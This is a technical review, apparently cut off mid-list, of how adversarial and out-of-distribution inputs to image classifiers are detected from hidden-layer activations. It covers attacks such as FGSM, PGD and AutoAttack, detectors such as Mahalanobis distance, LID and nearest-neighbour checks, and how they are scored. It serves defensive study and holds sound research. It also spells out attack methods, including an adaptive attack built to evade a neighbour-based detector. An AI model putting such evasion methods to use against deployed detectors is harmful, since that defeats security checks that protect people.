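# Detecting adversarial inputs from hidden-layer activations and explanations of neural classifiers

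## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and how detectors are scored

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or network connections into attacks and ordinary traffic. Training adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. A good classifier is then right most of the time on new inputs that resemble those examples. But an attacker can change its answer by altering an input too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier also assigns a class to inputs that belong to none of its classes, often with high confidence.

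One response is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which is a rule or second model that decides whether to flag an input before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. Some detectors examine the raw input, some examine only the final answer, and others examine the values the network computes in between or explanations derived from those values.

### From image to label

Take ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 1,000 classes. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. The number that a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a layer form a vector. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, later ones to more complex combinations.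 The last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, outputs a vector h, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50. The final layer turns h into one raw score per class, the logits:

z = Wh + b

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights per class and b is a vector of constants. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier labels the input with the class that has the largest p, and that p is its confidence. The probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, so the classifier cannot label an input as belonging to none of them.

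A toy classifier has four penultimate neurons, three classes and b = 0. The rows of W are (2, −1, 1, −1) for cat, (1, −1, −2, 2) for dog and (0, 1, 3, −3) for ship. An image with activations h = (3, 1, 0, 0) gets the logits 5, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A second image with h = (3, 1, 9, 9) gets the same logits, and therefore the same probabilities, because the contributions of the third and fourth neurons cancel in every row. If no cat in the training data ever drove those two neurons above 1, the second image is suspicious, but this can't be detected from the output.

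ResNet-50 maps 2,048 activations to 1,000 logits, so h can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Confidence is sensitive to even fewer directions. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) show that, to a first approximation, small movements of h change confidence along only one direction. In ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 768 penultimate activations, small movements along the other 767 directions therefore leave confidence approximately unchanged. Shin and Kim add that this alone does not establish which of these directions carry useful information, which is an empirical question.

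Another reason to look at the penultimate layer is how training shapes it. The final layer can only draw flat boundaries, so training makes the earlier layers map inputs to positions that such boundaries can separate by class. Distances between activation vectors therefore reflect class membership much better than distances between the inputs' pixel values do.

The penultimate layer is a sensible default, but it is less clear that it is the best layer. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) applied each model's own output stage to every layer of several pretrained image models and measured how well the resulting confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For most models the last layer was the best single choice, though averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers could do better. The comparison somewhat favours the last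 layer, because the output stage was built for it. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the opposite tendency in the smaller network ResNet-18, where several intermediate layers beat the logits. However, it picked the best layer using knowledge of the unfamiliar images that a working detector would not have.

### Adversarial inputs and the attacks that make them

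The problem is older than deep learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, date early known instances back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by adversarial inputs against the linear classifiers in spam filters. The usual formal definition, as Croce and Hein (2020) give it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, starts from an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. An altered image x′ is adversarial if it meets three conditions:

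- the largest logit for x′ belongs to a class other than c;
- the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, a limit fixed in advance;
- x′ is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three commonly used distances. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L0 is the number of altered pixels. On small colour images, Croce and Hein used an L∞ limit of ε = 0.031, which allows each colour value to change by up to about 8 steps out of 255.

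The size limit is meant to ensure that a person would still see the same thing, though Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measures human perception perfectly. Real attackers do not keep to the limit. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. In network security, the constraint is instead that the altered program or traffic must remain valid and still perform its function.

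Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs with weights of average size m. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes push the sum the same way, and it increases by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and an invisible shift of 1/255 (one brightness step) in each value, the sum increases by about 5.9.

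Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea to a whole network in one step. It computes how the classifier's loss L, a measure of its error, responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so low confidence is not a reliable sign that an input is adversarial.

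Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the size limit after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it a standard test. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier choose a wrong class, and a setting controls how confident the classifier should be in that class. The Square attack, from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), changes square patches at random positions and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to an error. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks in a fixed configuration: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, an attack called FAB, and Square.

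FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. Square is a black-box attack and needs only the class scores. AutoAttack combines both kinds because some defences make gradients useless without making the classifier harder to fool. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from papers proposing defences, nearly all proved weaker than their designers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. In their standard form, all five attacks target only the classifier. A detector-aware attack, which tries to fool the classifier and the detector together, is a harder test.

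### Kinds of bad input

Adversarial inputs are only one cause of wrong answers. Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, list three others: out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, corrupted inputs, and clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The table illustrates them for a classifier that tells apes from bears, an example from Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Many tests leave out the case in the last row.

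| Case | Example | Altered? | True class on the list? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Ape photo plus computed noise, labelled bear | On purpose | Yes | Wrong |
| OOD | A house number | No | No | Wrong, whatever it is |
| Corrupted | Ape photo with motion blur | By accident | Yes | Right or wrong |
| Clean but misclassified | Ordinary ape photo, labelled bear | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Perturbed, still correct | Ape photo plus computed noise, labelled ape | On purpose | Yes | Right |

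The boundaries between these kinds of input are not sharp, especially for OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes semantic shifts, which introduce classes the model never saw, from covariate shifts, which change an input's appearance but leave its label valid. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a picture of an aeroplane is a semantic shift, so neither label is right, while a cartoon of a cat is a covariate shift that the classifier may well label correctly. From here on, "OOD input" mostly means an input with a semantic shift.

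Mixing up these cases distorts tests. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish a failure label, which records whether the classifier was wrong, from an outlier label, which records whether the input came from another distribution. Much OOD research cites failures as its motivation but scores detectors on outliers. Suppose a classifier correctly labels an ape whose breed was absent from the training data. Flagging that image may count as correct under the outlier label but counts as an error under the failure label. If the classifier calls an ordinary ape photo a bear, flagging it is correct under the failure label and an error under the outlier label. When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research communities on failures, plain softmax confidence did best overall. Shin and Kim also report that detectors designed for OOD inputs are worse than softmax confidence at finding a classifier's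 own mistakes. This makes sense because a misclassified ordinary photo can have activations typical of the wrong class, so it doesn't look unusual to a detector.

Researchers must also decide how to treat perturbed inputs that the classifier still gets right. Gorbett and Blanchard leave them out of their detector's training data because they see no reason to withhold an input the classifier handles correctly. A security team might disagree, since a failed attack is still evidence of an attacker. Either choice is defensible, but it affects the detector's measured performance. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained their digit network on attacked images with correct labels, and its error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, so it classified more than four in five correctly. If a test on that network counted every perturbed image as adversarial, it would mostly measure how well a detector finds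 perturbations that don't fool the network.

### Explanations as a source of evidence

Besides raw activations, a detector can use an explanation: an account of what a particular prediction depended on. Explanations take several forms.

An attribution gives each input feature or neuron a share of the credit for a prediction. The shares are easy to calculate in the toy classifier because the cat logit is a sum of weight times activation. The four neurons contribute 6, −1, 0 and 0 for the first image and 6, −1, 9 and −9 for the second, so the attributions differ even though both add up to 5. Deeper parts of a network have no such simple sum, so calculating the shares requires methods such as SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit.

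An example-based explanation points to training examples instead, such as the five training images whose activation vectors are closest to the new image's, or the images that most influenced the prediction. A rule gives conditions under which the classifier produces a certain answer. For example, if the first neuron exceeds 2 and the third stays below 1, the answer is cat. The first toy image satisfies that rule. The classifier also labels the second image cat, but that image doesn't satisfy the rule, and a detector could treat the mismatch as a warning.

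All three describe how the classifier reached an answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. A detector can use these explanations only if those for wrong answers differ systematically from those for right ones.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors output a score and flag an input when the score exceeds a threshold. Here, bad inputs are those the detector should flag, and good inputs are the rest. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve as one number.

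AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a detector that scores every bad input above every good one has an AUROC of 1.

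Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low FPR. A detector that ranks 90% of bad inputs above every good one and the other 10% below them all has an AUROC of 0.9, and it can catch 90% of bad inputs without a false alarm. A detector that ranks 10% of good inputs above every bad one and the other 90% below them all also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches nothing at an FPR of 1%. For this reason *NeuroTrace* (2026), which treats adversarial detection as a security problem, also reports the TPR at 1% FPR and the FPR at 95% TPR.

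A detector's AUROC also depends on the attack. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested one detector on one image classifier and reported AUROCs of 0.982 against PGD, 0.972 against AutoAttack, 0.888 against Square and 0.880 against FGSM. FGSM, a crude one-step attack, was the hardest to detect, so a detector that works well against strong attacks may be less reliable against weak ones.

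### Why most alarms can be false

TPR and AUROC don't depend on how common adversarial inputs are, but the share of alarms that are real does. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are adversarial, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000 inputs, which adds 49,950 false alarms. Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms, or 1.8%, are real.

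The share of alarms that are real is called precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), on detecting AI-generated images, gives the general formula, in which π is the share of bad inputs in the stream:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

With TPR held at 90%, it yields these values:

| Share of bad inputs | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
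| 10% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

The top row represents laboratory conditions. Gorbett and Blanchard, for example, tested on equal numbers of correct and erroneous inputs, which is a sound way to compare detectors but a poor guide to what an operator would experience. Stefan Axelsson raised this problem for network intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate must be. The formula gives the required rate for any given case. For half of all alarms to be real when one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with a TPR of 90% needs an FPR of about 0.09%.

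Operators can also change the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. In the phishing case, about 2.2% of the 4,600 uncertain samples were adversarial. At that rate, the detector with 90% TPR and 5% FPR would raise roughly 90 real alarms and 225 false ones, a precision of 29%. This assumes that the FPR stays at 5% on uncertain samples, but it could easily be higher, since inputs that confuse the classifier may also score as anomalous on the detector.

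## Measuring an activation's distance from the training data

The second toy image looked suspicious because no cat in the training data had similar activations. A detector can make the same comparison across thousands of neurons, in four steps:

1. Run clean inputs with known labels through the trained classifier and store the activations of one or more layers.
2. Run the new input through the classifier and note its activations and its predicted class.
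3. Compute a score for how unusual these activations are compared with the stored ones, usually those of the predicted class.
4. Flag the input if its score is higher than those of, say, 99% of held-out clean inputs, which gives an FPR of about 1%.

Distance from the training data can reveal an adversarial input because standard attacks such as FGSM and PGD don't try to keep activations close to that data. To get an ape photo labelled bear, an attacker has to push its final activations across the boundary between the two classes, but not necessarily to where the activations of real bear photos lie. They may still end up there, in which case distance won't reveal the attack.

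The detectors below differ mainly in the third step. Their scores can also flag inputs from unfamiliar classes, but the evidence here is about adversarial inputs.

### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, scored a new input by how densely the training data fill the space around its penultimate activations h. Let h₁ to hₙ be the stored activations of the predicted class. The density estimate is

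density(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / σ²)

Each stored activation adds to the total an amount that shrinks quickly with its distance from h. An activation equal to h adds 1, one at distance σ adds 0.37, and one at distance 2σ adds 0.02. A low total means the classifier has labelled the input as, say, a bear, although few bears in the training data produced similar activations. The designer has to choose σ. Every new input looks isolated if σ is too small, and all new inputs look alike if it is too large.

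This method assumes nothing about the shape of a class. If a class contains two clusters, such as cats seen from the front and cats seen from the side, the density is high in both and low in the gap between them.

Distance from the training data is harder to interpret when activations have many dimensions. ResNet-50's training set has roughly 1,300 photographs per class, too few to fill a space of 2,048 dimensions, so even an ordinary new photograph may be far from all of them. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general weakness of detectors that model the density of a layer's activations.

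As a second signal, Feinman and colleagues measured how much the classifier's output varied when they randomly switched off some of its neurons. They combined the two signals with a logistic regression, a simple model that weights its inputs and outputs a probability, and reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.93. Their non-adversarial inputs sensibly included images with random noise as well as unaltered ones, since a detector could otherwise score well by flagging any noise.

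### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarized each class by the mean μ of its activations and described their spread with a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries record how pairs of neurons vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from h to the class is

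d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

If the neurons vary independently, this simplifies to dividing each squared difference by that neuron's variance and adding up the results. Suppose a class has mean activations (2, 1) in two neurons, with variances 1 and 0.04. Two new inputs have activations (2.5, 1.6) and (3.5, 1):

| Activations | Ordinary distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
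| (2.5, 1.6) | 0.78 | 0.5²/1 + 0.6²/0.04 = 9.25 |
| (3.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5²/1 + 0²/0.04 = 2.25 |

The point (2.5, 1.6) is nearer in ordinary distance but much more unusual, because the second neuron hardly varies within the class, so a difference of 0.6 is three standard deviations. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to convert distances into probabilities. About 1% of the class would have a squared distance of 9.25 or more, and about 32% would have 2.25 or more.

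The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix also affect the distance. If two neurons each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an input that raises both to 1 above their means has a squared distance of about 1.05. An input that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 has a squared distance of 20, even though each neuron is within its normal range.

Lee and colleagues used one covariance matrix for all classes, which gives a more stable estimate but assumes that every class has the same spread. At each layer, they measured the distance to the nearest class, which need not be the predicted one. If the classifier labels a photo "bear" but its activations in an earlier layer are close to the ape mean, the distance at that layer is small, even though the mismatch between bear and ape is what a detector should detect. They then combined the distances from the different layers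 using a logistic regression, with weights learned from examples of adversarial and clean inputs.

Raghuram and colleagues doubt that the Gaussian assumption suits intermediate layers, where activations can't be negative and a class can form several clusters. If a class has two clusters, its mean may fall in the empty space between them. An input with activations near that mean would have a Mahalanobis distance of almost zero, but kernel density would flag it.

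### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Activation vectors usually occupy only a small part of their space. Raghuram and colleagues estimated that the 512 penultimate activations of a ResNet-34 classifier effectively vary in about nine dimensions. An attack can push an input's activations out of this region in many directions. Ma and colleagues (2018) based a detector on that possibility in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*.

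Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of points within it. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵐ. The detector finds the k stored activations nearest to h and sorts their distances from r₁, the smallest, to rₖ, the largest. The estimate is

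LID(h) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7, while four at 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and 4 give 6.7. In the second case, hardly any points are close by and many lie at nearly the same distance further out, which is typical of high-dimensional surroundings or of a point that lies away from the data. LID depends only on the ratios of the distances, so multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change it.

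Ma and colleagues estimated the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of activations at each layer and trained a logistic regression on these estimates to separate adversarial from clean inputs. Raghuram and colleagues point out that the estimates ignore classes. LID can reveal an activation in an unusual location, but not an activation typical of an ape that the classifier has labeled "bear".

### Labels of the nearest neighbours

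A simpler check looks at the labels of the nearest stored activations and ignores their exact distances. Carrara and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Example Attacks to Deep Neural Networks*, applied scoring rules from nearest-neighbour classification to hidden-layer activations, with the aim of separating correctly classified images from adversarial ones. The simplest such rule is

score(h) = (number of the k nearest neighbours with the predicted label) / k

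If the classifier labels an image "bear" and only two of its ten nearest neighbours are bears, the score is 0.2, and the detector should treat the label as unreliable.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018) extended the check to many layers in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. For a candidate class c, they counted all the neighbours with a different label:

α(c) = Σ over layers (number of neighbours whose label is not c)

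Suppose the method examines four layers with ten neighbours each, and the classifier labels an image bear. From the earliest layer to the latest, 1, 2, 5 and 10 of the neighbours are bears, so the number that are not bears is α(bear) = 9 + 8 + 5 + 0 = 22. Neighbours in early layers often have mixed labels even for clean inputs, so the method compares this number with the same count for held-out clean inputs and their true classes. If 12 out of 1,000 have a count of 22 or more, the credibility of the label is 1.2%. A check of the last layer alone would have found no disagreement with the label, because all ten neighbours there are bears.

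This detector needs no adversarial inputs for training, and a person can inspect the neighbours it uses as evidence. But it has to store activations for every layer it uses and search them for each new input.

### Combining the evidence from several layers

Raghuram and colleagues treated the problem as a series of statistical tests, one per layer. Their detector also starts from the labels of the nearest neighbours, but it uses more of the information in them. For each class and layer, it first estimates the typical mix of neighbour labels. It then measures how far the new input's counts k₁ to kₘ, for the m classes, depart from the typical shares π₁ to πₘ:

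T = Σᵢ kᵢ log( kᵢ / (k πᵢ) )

Suppose the neighbours of images labelled cat are typically 80% cats, 15% dogs and 5% ships. A new image with six cats and four dogs among its ten neighbours gets T = 2.2. An image with six cats and four ships gets T = 6.6, because ships are rarer than dogs among the neighbours of cat images. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors would count four mismatches in both cases.

T has a different typical range in each layer, so the detector converts each layer's T into a p-value, the share of clean inputs with the same predicted class whose T is at least as large. It then combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. This can reveal a pattern that no single layer shows clearly. For example, four layers with p-values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 give a combined p-value of about 0.006 if the layers are independent.

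Layers of one network are not independent, since each computes its activations from those of earlier layers. Raghuram and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives to Fisher's method, which assumes independence. One was a harmonic mean, which tolerates dependence better, and the other treats the results from all layers as one vector and measures how unusual it is. Fisher's method still did best in most of their comparisons. Its false assumption does less harm than it might seem to, because the detector uses the combined value only to rank inputs and takes its threshold from clean data.

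The last step uses a property specific to adversarial inputs. An adversarial ape photo labelled bear should look unusual for a bear but fairly normal for an ape. The detector repeats the calculation for every class and obtains a combined p-value q for each. Its final score is

score = log( largest q among the other classes / q of the predicted class )

If the photo has a q of 0.001 as a bear and 0.3 as an ape, the score is log(300), or 5.7. A clean bear photo with a q of 0.4 as a bear and 0.002 as the next most likely class scores −5.3. An unusual photo that fits no class well scores between these two, so the score partly separates tampered photos from unusual ones.

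Raghuram and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They chose attacks with very small perturbations, including a PGD attack that changed each colour value by at most one brightness step. Their main measure was average precision, which is precision averaged over different true positive rates. On CIFAR-10 the detector reached 0.77 against this PGD attack and 0.97 against Carlini-Wagner, and on SVHN it reached 0.74 and 0.96.

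Using all layers instead of the logits alone helped only in some cases. Against PGD on SVHN, it raised average precision from 0.63 to 0.74. The logits alone gave 0.97 against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, and the other layers added nothing. Carlini-Wagner works directly on the logits, which may be why most of the evidence is in the logits.

The new detector did better than five others, including the Mahalanobis, LID and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors detectors, in almost all tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and the Mahalanobis detector did well in some tests and failed in others, while LID did poorly in nearly all of them. One round of the CIFAR-10 experiment took the new detector about 3 minutes, compared with 12 for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, 15 for Mahalanobis and 50 for LID.

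### An attack on the neighbours themselves

An attacker can try to defeat a detector based on neighbours by changing the neighbours. Raghuram and colleagues built such an attack to test their method. Their attacker knows the classifier completely but the detector only in part, and may not know the detector's threshold or which layers it uses.

The attack picks the class that the classifier considers second most likely as its target c′, and searches for a perturbation δ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

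J(δ) = ‖δ‖² + λ log S(c) − λ log S(c′)

S(c) measures how close the altered image's activations are, over all layers, to the stored activations of its original class c, and S(c′) does the same for the target class c′. The search keeps the change to the image small while moving its activations away from the original class and towards the target. The constant λ sets the balance between these two aims, and the attack looks for the smallest λ that succeeds. A count of neighbours changes only in jumps, which leaves the attack no gradient to follow, so Raghuram and colleagues replaced it with a weight that shrinks smoothly with distance, as in kernel density estimation.

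The results varied by image collection:

- On CIFAR-10 the detector still did better than its competitors in most comparisons, although Mahalanobis slightly outperformed one of its variants when the measure covered only low FPRs.
- On SVHN a competing detector that adds noise to the input and watches the class scores had the higher average precision. The neighbour-based detector kept an advantage at low FPRs for the smallest perturbations.
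- On MNIST the version with Fisher's method got much worse as the perturbations grew, while the version that treats all layers as one vector did better than every competitor.

Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the Fisher version did worse on MNIST because the attack had optimized its images against that version. They never attacked the other version directly, so its good score may only mean that it was not the target. The attack's objective also uses closeness to neighbours and omits the detector's final score, which an attacker who knew the whole detector could optimize against directly.

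### Later scores close to chance

The early results made these distances look promising, but later comparisons are much less favourable. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, list scores for several of them as baselines for their own detector, which looks for inconsistencies between layers. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110 classifier, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors has these AUROCs:

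| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.62 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.62 |
| Square | 0.59 |
| AutoAttack | 0.52 |
| PGD | 0.51 |

This is little better than chance against PGD and AutoAttack. Another nearest-neighbour defence, by Dubey and colleagues (2019), scores between 0.53 and 0.73 on the same five attacks.

What explains the distance between these numbers and the earlier ones? One candidate is the detector's training data. LID learns from examples of attacks, so its score can depend heavily on whether the test attack was among them. Yun and colleagues give both cases, and they also give results for ImageNet, the large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, where the classifier was a DenseNet-121:

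| Detector | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, attack seen in training | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LID, attack unseen | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Dubey and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

LID's performance on ImageNet depends almost entirely on training with the attack used to test it. Its score against PGD falls from 0.98 to 0.53 when its training data exclude that attack, so reporting only the first number would be badly misleading. Raghuram and colleagues found a similar problem with the Mahalanobis detector. On CIFAR-10, it was among the best when trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on PGD, but it did poorly when they swapped the two attacks.

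Training data can't explain the low scores of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, though, because that method learns only from clean inputs. It also can't explain why LID scores only 0.68 against PGD on CIFAR-10, even after training on that attack.

Stronger attacks are another possible cause. PGD keeps increasing the classifier's loss after the label has changed, which can move the activations so far into the wrong class that all their neighbours have the wrong label too. The CIFAR-10 scores fit this explanation, because PGD and AutoAttack are the hardest attacks to detect there. The ImageNet scores fit it less well, because Deep k-Nearest Neighbors gets 0.78 against PGD but only 0.69 against Carlini-Wagner, which looks for the smallest input change that flips the label.

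How well these methods work clearly depends on the network and the images. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does far better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, while the defence by Dubey and colleagues does worse. The two tests differ in classifier, image size and number of classes, so it is unclear which of these is responsible.

Some of the gap may come from how a detector uses the neighbours. The detector of Raghuram and colleagues also relies on neighbour labels, and it was useful on CIFAR-10, although against a weaker PGD attack and with a different classifier. It compressed the activations of each large layer before searching for neighbours, reducing one early layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier from 65,536 activations to 330. In the same experiments, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors searched the full vectors, as its designers intended. In so many dimensions, the nearest and farthest training examples can be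 almost equally far away, so the neighbours' labels may mean little. Compression is therefore a plausible explanation, but Raghuram and colleagues did not test its effect separately. They did test the final score's comparison with other classes, and removing it lowered average precision against PGD on CIFAR-10 only from 0.77 to 0.75.

So activations may still contain the information needed for detection, despite the low scores. But the scores show that a good result for one of these detectors on one network and attack is weak evidence of how it will do on others, and that a score from a detector trained on the test attack shouldn't count as evidence about unseen attacks.

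### A more careful Mahalanobis distance

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, returned to the Mahalanobis distance and tried to improve its estimate of normal activations. The stored data can include activations from mislabelled or otherwise odd inputs, which inflate the variances and so shrink the distances of inputs that should stand out. If a few bad training images raised the second neuron's variance from 0.04 to 0.36 in the earlier example, the squared distance of the point (2.5, 1.6) would fall from 9.25 to 1.25, and the point would look ordinary.

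The proposed remedy is a robust estimate of the mean and covariance. One version looks for the subset of stored inputs, perhaps three quarters of them, whose activations are most tightly packed. It estimates the mean and covariance from an initial subset, keeps the inputs with the smallest distances as the next subset, and repeats until the subset stops changing. A second version discards individual activation values and keeps the rest of the input's activations, which discards less data when only a few neurons have unusual values.

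Zhang and colleagues also gave each class its own covariance matrix, where Lee and colleagues had used a single one. To keep the estimates manageable, they built each matrix from a pattern common to all classes and a part specific to the class, and they first compressed the activations with a random projection. The score is the smallest distance to any class:

d² = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

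They compared this score with LID and with the original Mahalanobis detector. On CIFAR-10, it matched or beat both detectors against FGSM and BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it did worse than the original Mahalanobis detector against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary.

Zhang and colleagues blame unstable covariance estimates, which is plausible because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix for 512 activations has 131,328 distinct entries, and 500 images are too few to determine them all or even to produce an invertible matrix. Compression and the common pattern ease this problem but discard detail. The single matrix of Lee and colleagues describes each class more crudely, but it can be estimated from all 50,000 training images.

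## Recognising out-of-distribution inputs at the penultimate layer

Ideally, a cat-and-dog classifier shown a photo of an aeroplane would divide its confidence evenly between the two classes, and its low confidence would be enough to flag the photo. Flagging inputs this way works to some extent. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers from SVHN. Its average confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on the house numbers, and confidence separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.85. But many of the house numbers still got high confidence, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this.

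### Why confidence can stay high

The proof by Hein and colleagues covers ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If you multiply an input by a growing factor t, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the largest logit pulls ahead of every other logit j at a constant rate gⱼ, and the confidence is

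p = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ − gⱼt))

The constants kⱼ don't depend on t, so every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and p approaches 1. In the toy classifier, doubling the activations of the first cat image doubles its logits to 10, 4 and 2 and raises the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%, even if no training image had such activations.

Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so real images can't grow without limit and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the idea on random noise. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence once they multiplied the noise by about 8. When they cut the pixel values back to the valid range, the classifier's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

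One remedy is to change the classifier. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score exceeds the others far from the training data. The detection scores below leave the trained classifier unchanged and use information that softmax discards.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, also added an "unknown" class, but they calculated its score after training. Their method, OpenMax, has four steps:

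1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the classifier labelled correctly.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to the class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (they used 20). The Weibull distribution is a standard model for extreme values.
3. For a new input, measure the distance d to the mean of each of the m highest-scoring classes (they used m = 10), and read off the probability F(d) that the input is an outlier for that class.
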